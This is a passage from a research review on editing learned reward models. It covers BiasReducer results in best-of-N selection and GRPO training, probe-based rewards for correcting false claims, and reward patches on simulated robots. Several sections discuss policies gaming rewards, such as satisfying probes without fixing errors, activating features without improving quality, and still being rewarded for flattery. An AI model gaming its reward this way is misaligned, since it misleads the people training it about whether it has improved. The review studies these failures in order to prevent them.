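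Work from 2026 gives little reason to expect an edit to remove the problem. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a theorem that if two reward functions, such as an edited reward and the one people actually want, are both non-constant, some change of policy will raise one and lower the other. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, note an exception for rewards that rank all policies identically. The practical question is how far a policy can be optimised against an edited reward before its answers get worse.

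Aouad and colleagues studied how this limit depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, moving further from the original policy brings no more benefit. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the best gold scores well, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well. If we ignore constants, 500 times as much data raises the limit by only about 40%.

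A weight edit adds no comparisons, so this theory gives no reason to let a policy move further after the edit. An editor who knows that longer answers aren't necessarily better does contribute information, but the theory doesn't account for it. Aouad and colleagues selected from up to 8,192 sampled answers or reweighted the samples, and they leave policy training for future work.

### BiasReducer in selection and training

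Liu, Miao and colleagues tested BiasReducer in both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, using one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and two small policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The main edit changed the dense reward head along up to four covariance directions, rather than changing one sparse feature's weight. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 10 and separately marked whether the answer was unnecessarily verbose.

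For best-of-N, the original and edited heads chose from the same pools of answers:

| Policy | N | Quality, original → edited | Share verbose, original → edited | Words, original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 4.84 → 4.97 | 0.65 → 0.55 | 246 → 221 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 4.82 → 4.85 | 0.64 → 0.55 | 253 → 220 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 4.96 → 4.97 | 0.65 → 0.59 | 265 → 228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 4.16 → 4.39 | 0.70 → 0.57 | 263 → 225 |
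| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 4.54 → 4.58 | 0.72 → 0.57 | 263 → 218 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 4.43 → 4.49 | 0.74 → 0.62 | 267 → 225 |

Selecting with the edited head gave less verbose answers in all six cases, and they were no lower in quality. But as N rose from 16 to 256, the share of selected answers that were verbose rose from 0.55 to 0.59 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.62 for Llama, while answer length barely changed. Larger pools may contain more answers that are padded without being longer, and the edited head may still give these high scores. The increases are small enough to be chance, and the researchers report no error bars. Even best-of-256 has a KL divergence of only about 4.5 by the usual formula, $\log N - (N-1)/N$, compared with 8.0 for the largest pools that Aouad and colleagues used.

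For reinforcement learning, Liu, Miao and colleagues used a method called GRPO. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. They trained each policy for 80 rounds with the original head and again with the edited one, keeping the prompts, starting point and KL penalty the same. The judge then assessed answers to 100 new prompts:

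| Policy | Training reward | Quality | Share verbose | Share sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

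For Qwen, the edit prevented about three quarters of the increase in verbosity that the original reward caused. For Llama, training on the edited reward made the answers less verbose than before training. The edited head may therefore penalise verbosity instead of ignoring it. A penalty is useful while more than half the answers are padded, but longer training could make the answers too short.

With 100 prompts, the sampling error on the difference between 0.74 and 0.58 is about 0.07, so the reduction in verbosity is probably real. The sycophancy result for Qwen is a difference between four answers and eight, so it could be due to chance. Qwen's higher quality after training on the edited reward could also be due to chance, especially as Llama's quality was the same with either reward.

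This is the most direct evidence that an edit to a reward head can carry over to a trained policy, but it comes from one reward model, one AI judge and apparently one training run per condition. The published tables leave out the judge's marks for unsupported confidence, one of the attributes BiasReducer can edit. They also give no results from partway through training, so a reader can't tell whether quality was still rising after 80 rounds or had already peaked.

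### Training a policy against internal probes

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used signals from inside a model as the reward itself, aiming to get Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims. Their "features" were the outputs of probes (classifiers that read a model's internal states), not coordinates of a sparse autoencoder.

One pair of probes finds factual claims in an answer and flags those that are probably false. The policy then chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and writes a passage that does so. Another pair of probes estimates the probability that a retraction or correction has dealt with the error, which is used as the reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, supplied the probes' training labels.

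A policy could learn to satisfy the probes without fixing any errors, so Prasad, Watts and colleagues added several safeguards:

- During training, the reward probes read the internal states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text. The policy could change what it wrote, but it couldn't change the states directly to suit the probes.
- The original model also judged whether each passage was legible and on topic. The researchers multiplied these scores by the probe's score, so an unreadable passage earned little however much the probe favoured it.
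- An adjustable penalty kept corrections and retractions close to a ratio of 60 to 40. Without it, the policy might have retracted everything, because a retraction is easier to write than a correction.

The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 percentage points came from the policy making fewer false claims. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the policy wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The other 13 points came from the corrections themselves. The policy made 63.4 factual claims per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not simply become more cautious.

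The reward probes stayed useful throughout the 360 training steps. Gemini judged more of the policy's corrections and retractions successful as training went on, with most of the improvement by step 300. After training, the researchers used the probes to choose the best of 32 attempts. The success rates were almost the same whether the probes read the frozen model's states or the trained policy's own.

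Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and judged the results, so an error it consistently misses would not show up, although the researchers also checked examples by hand. Prasad and colleagues warn that with more optimisation, evading the probes might become easier than learning the intended behaviour. Their main results don't include a run without the safeguards, so it is unclear which safeguards were necessary.

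When someone edits a reward model, the first safeguard is normally already in place, because the reward model is a separate network that stays fixed while the policy trains. The other features in the weighted sum can act like the checks on legibility and topic, since they also reward other qualities. But their contributions are added to the edited feature's contribution rather than multiplied by it, so a large enough weight on the edited feature can outweigh them all.

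### Local patches to a learned reward

A weight edit changes the reward wherever a feature is active. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried a more local edit on simulated robots. Their reward model learns from demonstrations and gives high rewards to states that resemble them. A checker looks for highly rewarded states that break a rule, and the method lowers the reward around each one:

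$$r'(s) = \max\big(0,\; r_0(s) - \lambda S(s)\big).$$

Here $r_0$ is the learned reward, and $S$ is a sum of bell-shaped bumps, each centred on the reward model's internal representation of a flagged state. The reward model stays the same.

In one experiment, eight four-legged robots walked through narrow corridors in both directions. Patches for keeping a distance from other robots cut collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot, and patches for keeping to the right raised the share of time spent in the correct lane from 50% to 98%. Patches for staying away from walls would have seemed to work if only the reward had been checked, because they reduced the share of rewarded states that were too close to a wall from 18.9% to 6.0%. But the trained robots followed this rule only slightly better than before. Malomgré and Simoens point out that eight robots in a narrow corridor push one another against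 the walls.

In another experiment, the task conflicted with the rules. A simulated robot called Ant earned a reward for each checkpoint it passed, even while breaking rules on speed, tilt and hip movement. About 78% of the demonstration states also broke at least one rule. Patching cut the share of violations only from 88.4% to 80.2%, while the task score rose from 2.89 to 5.22. Violations fell further when the robot trained on the learned reward without the task reward. The unedited part of the total reward apparently still reinforced the behaviour that the patches discouraged.

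Lowering the learned reward at every step where the robot broke a rule cut violations to 1.9%, but the task score fell to 0.20 because the robot barely moved. So a low violation rate alone doesn't show that a policy trained on that reward does the task properly. These results are preliminary because most of the Ant runs stopped about halfway through the planned training.

The patches depend on a particular kind of reward model, and Malomgré and Simoens have not shown that they work on others. The conflict could arise in language models too. If an editor penalises a "flattery" feature but other features learned from people's preferences raise the reward for agreement, a policy may still get a higher reward by flattering users.

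### The missing test of single-feature edits

A literature search in October 2026 found no experiment that edited the weight of one sparse feature and then used the edited reward to train a policy or select its answers. Zhang and colleagues tested their edit to SARM only on existing answers, and Sun and colleagues did the same with SteerRM.

SARM would suit such an experiment because its reward is an exact sum of feature contributions. Researchers could train one policy on the original reward and another on the edited one, save copies at several stages, and have people or an independent model judge the answers. They could also calculate how much each feature contributed to the rise in reward. Suppose an editor raises the weight of "ethical considerations", and the average reward rises by 1.0 during training, of which 0.9 comes from that feature. If judges see no improvement in how the answers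 handle ethical questions, the policy has learned to activate the feature without improving the quality it was supposed to represent. If the editor instead sets a "length" feature to zero and the answers still get longer, the same calculation would show which remaining features add reward for the extra length.
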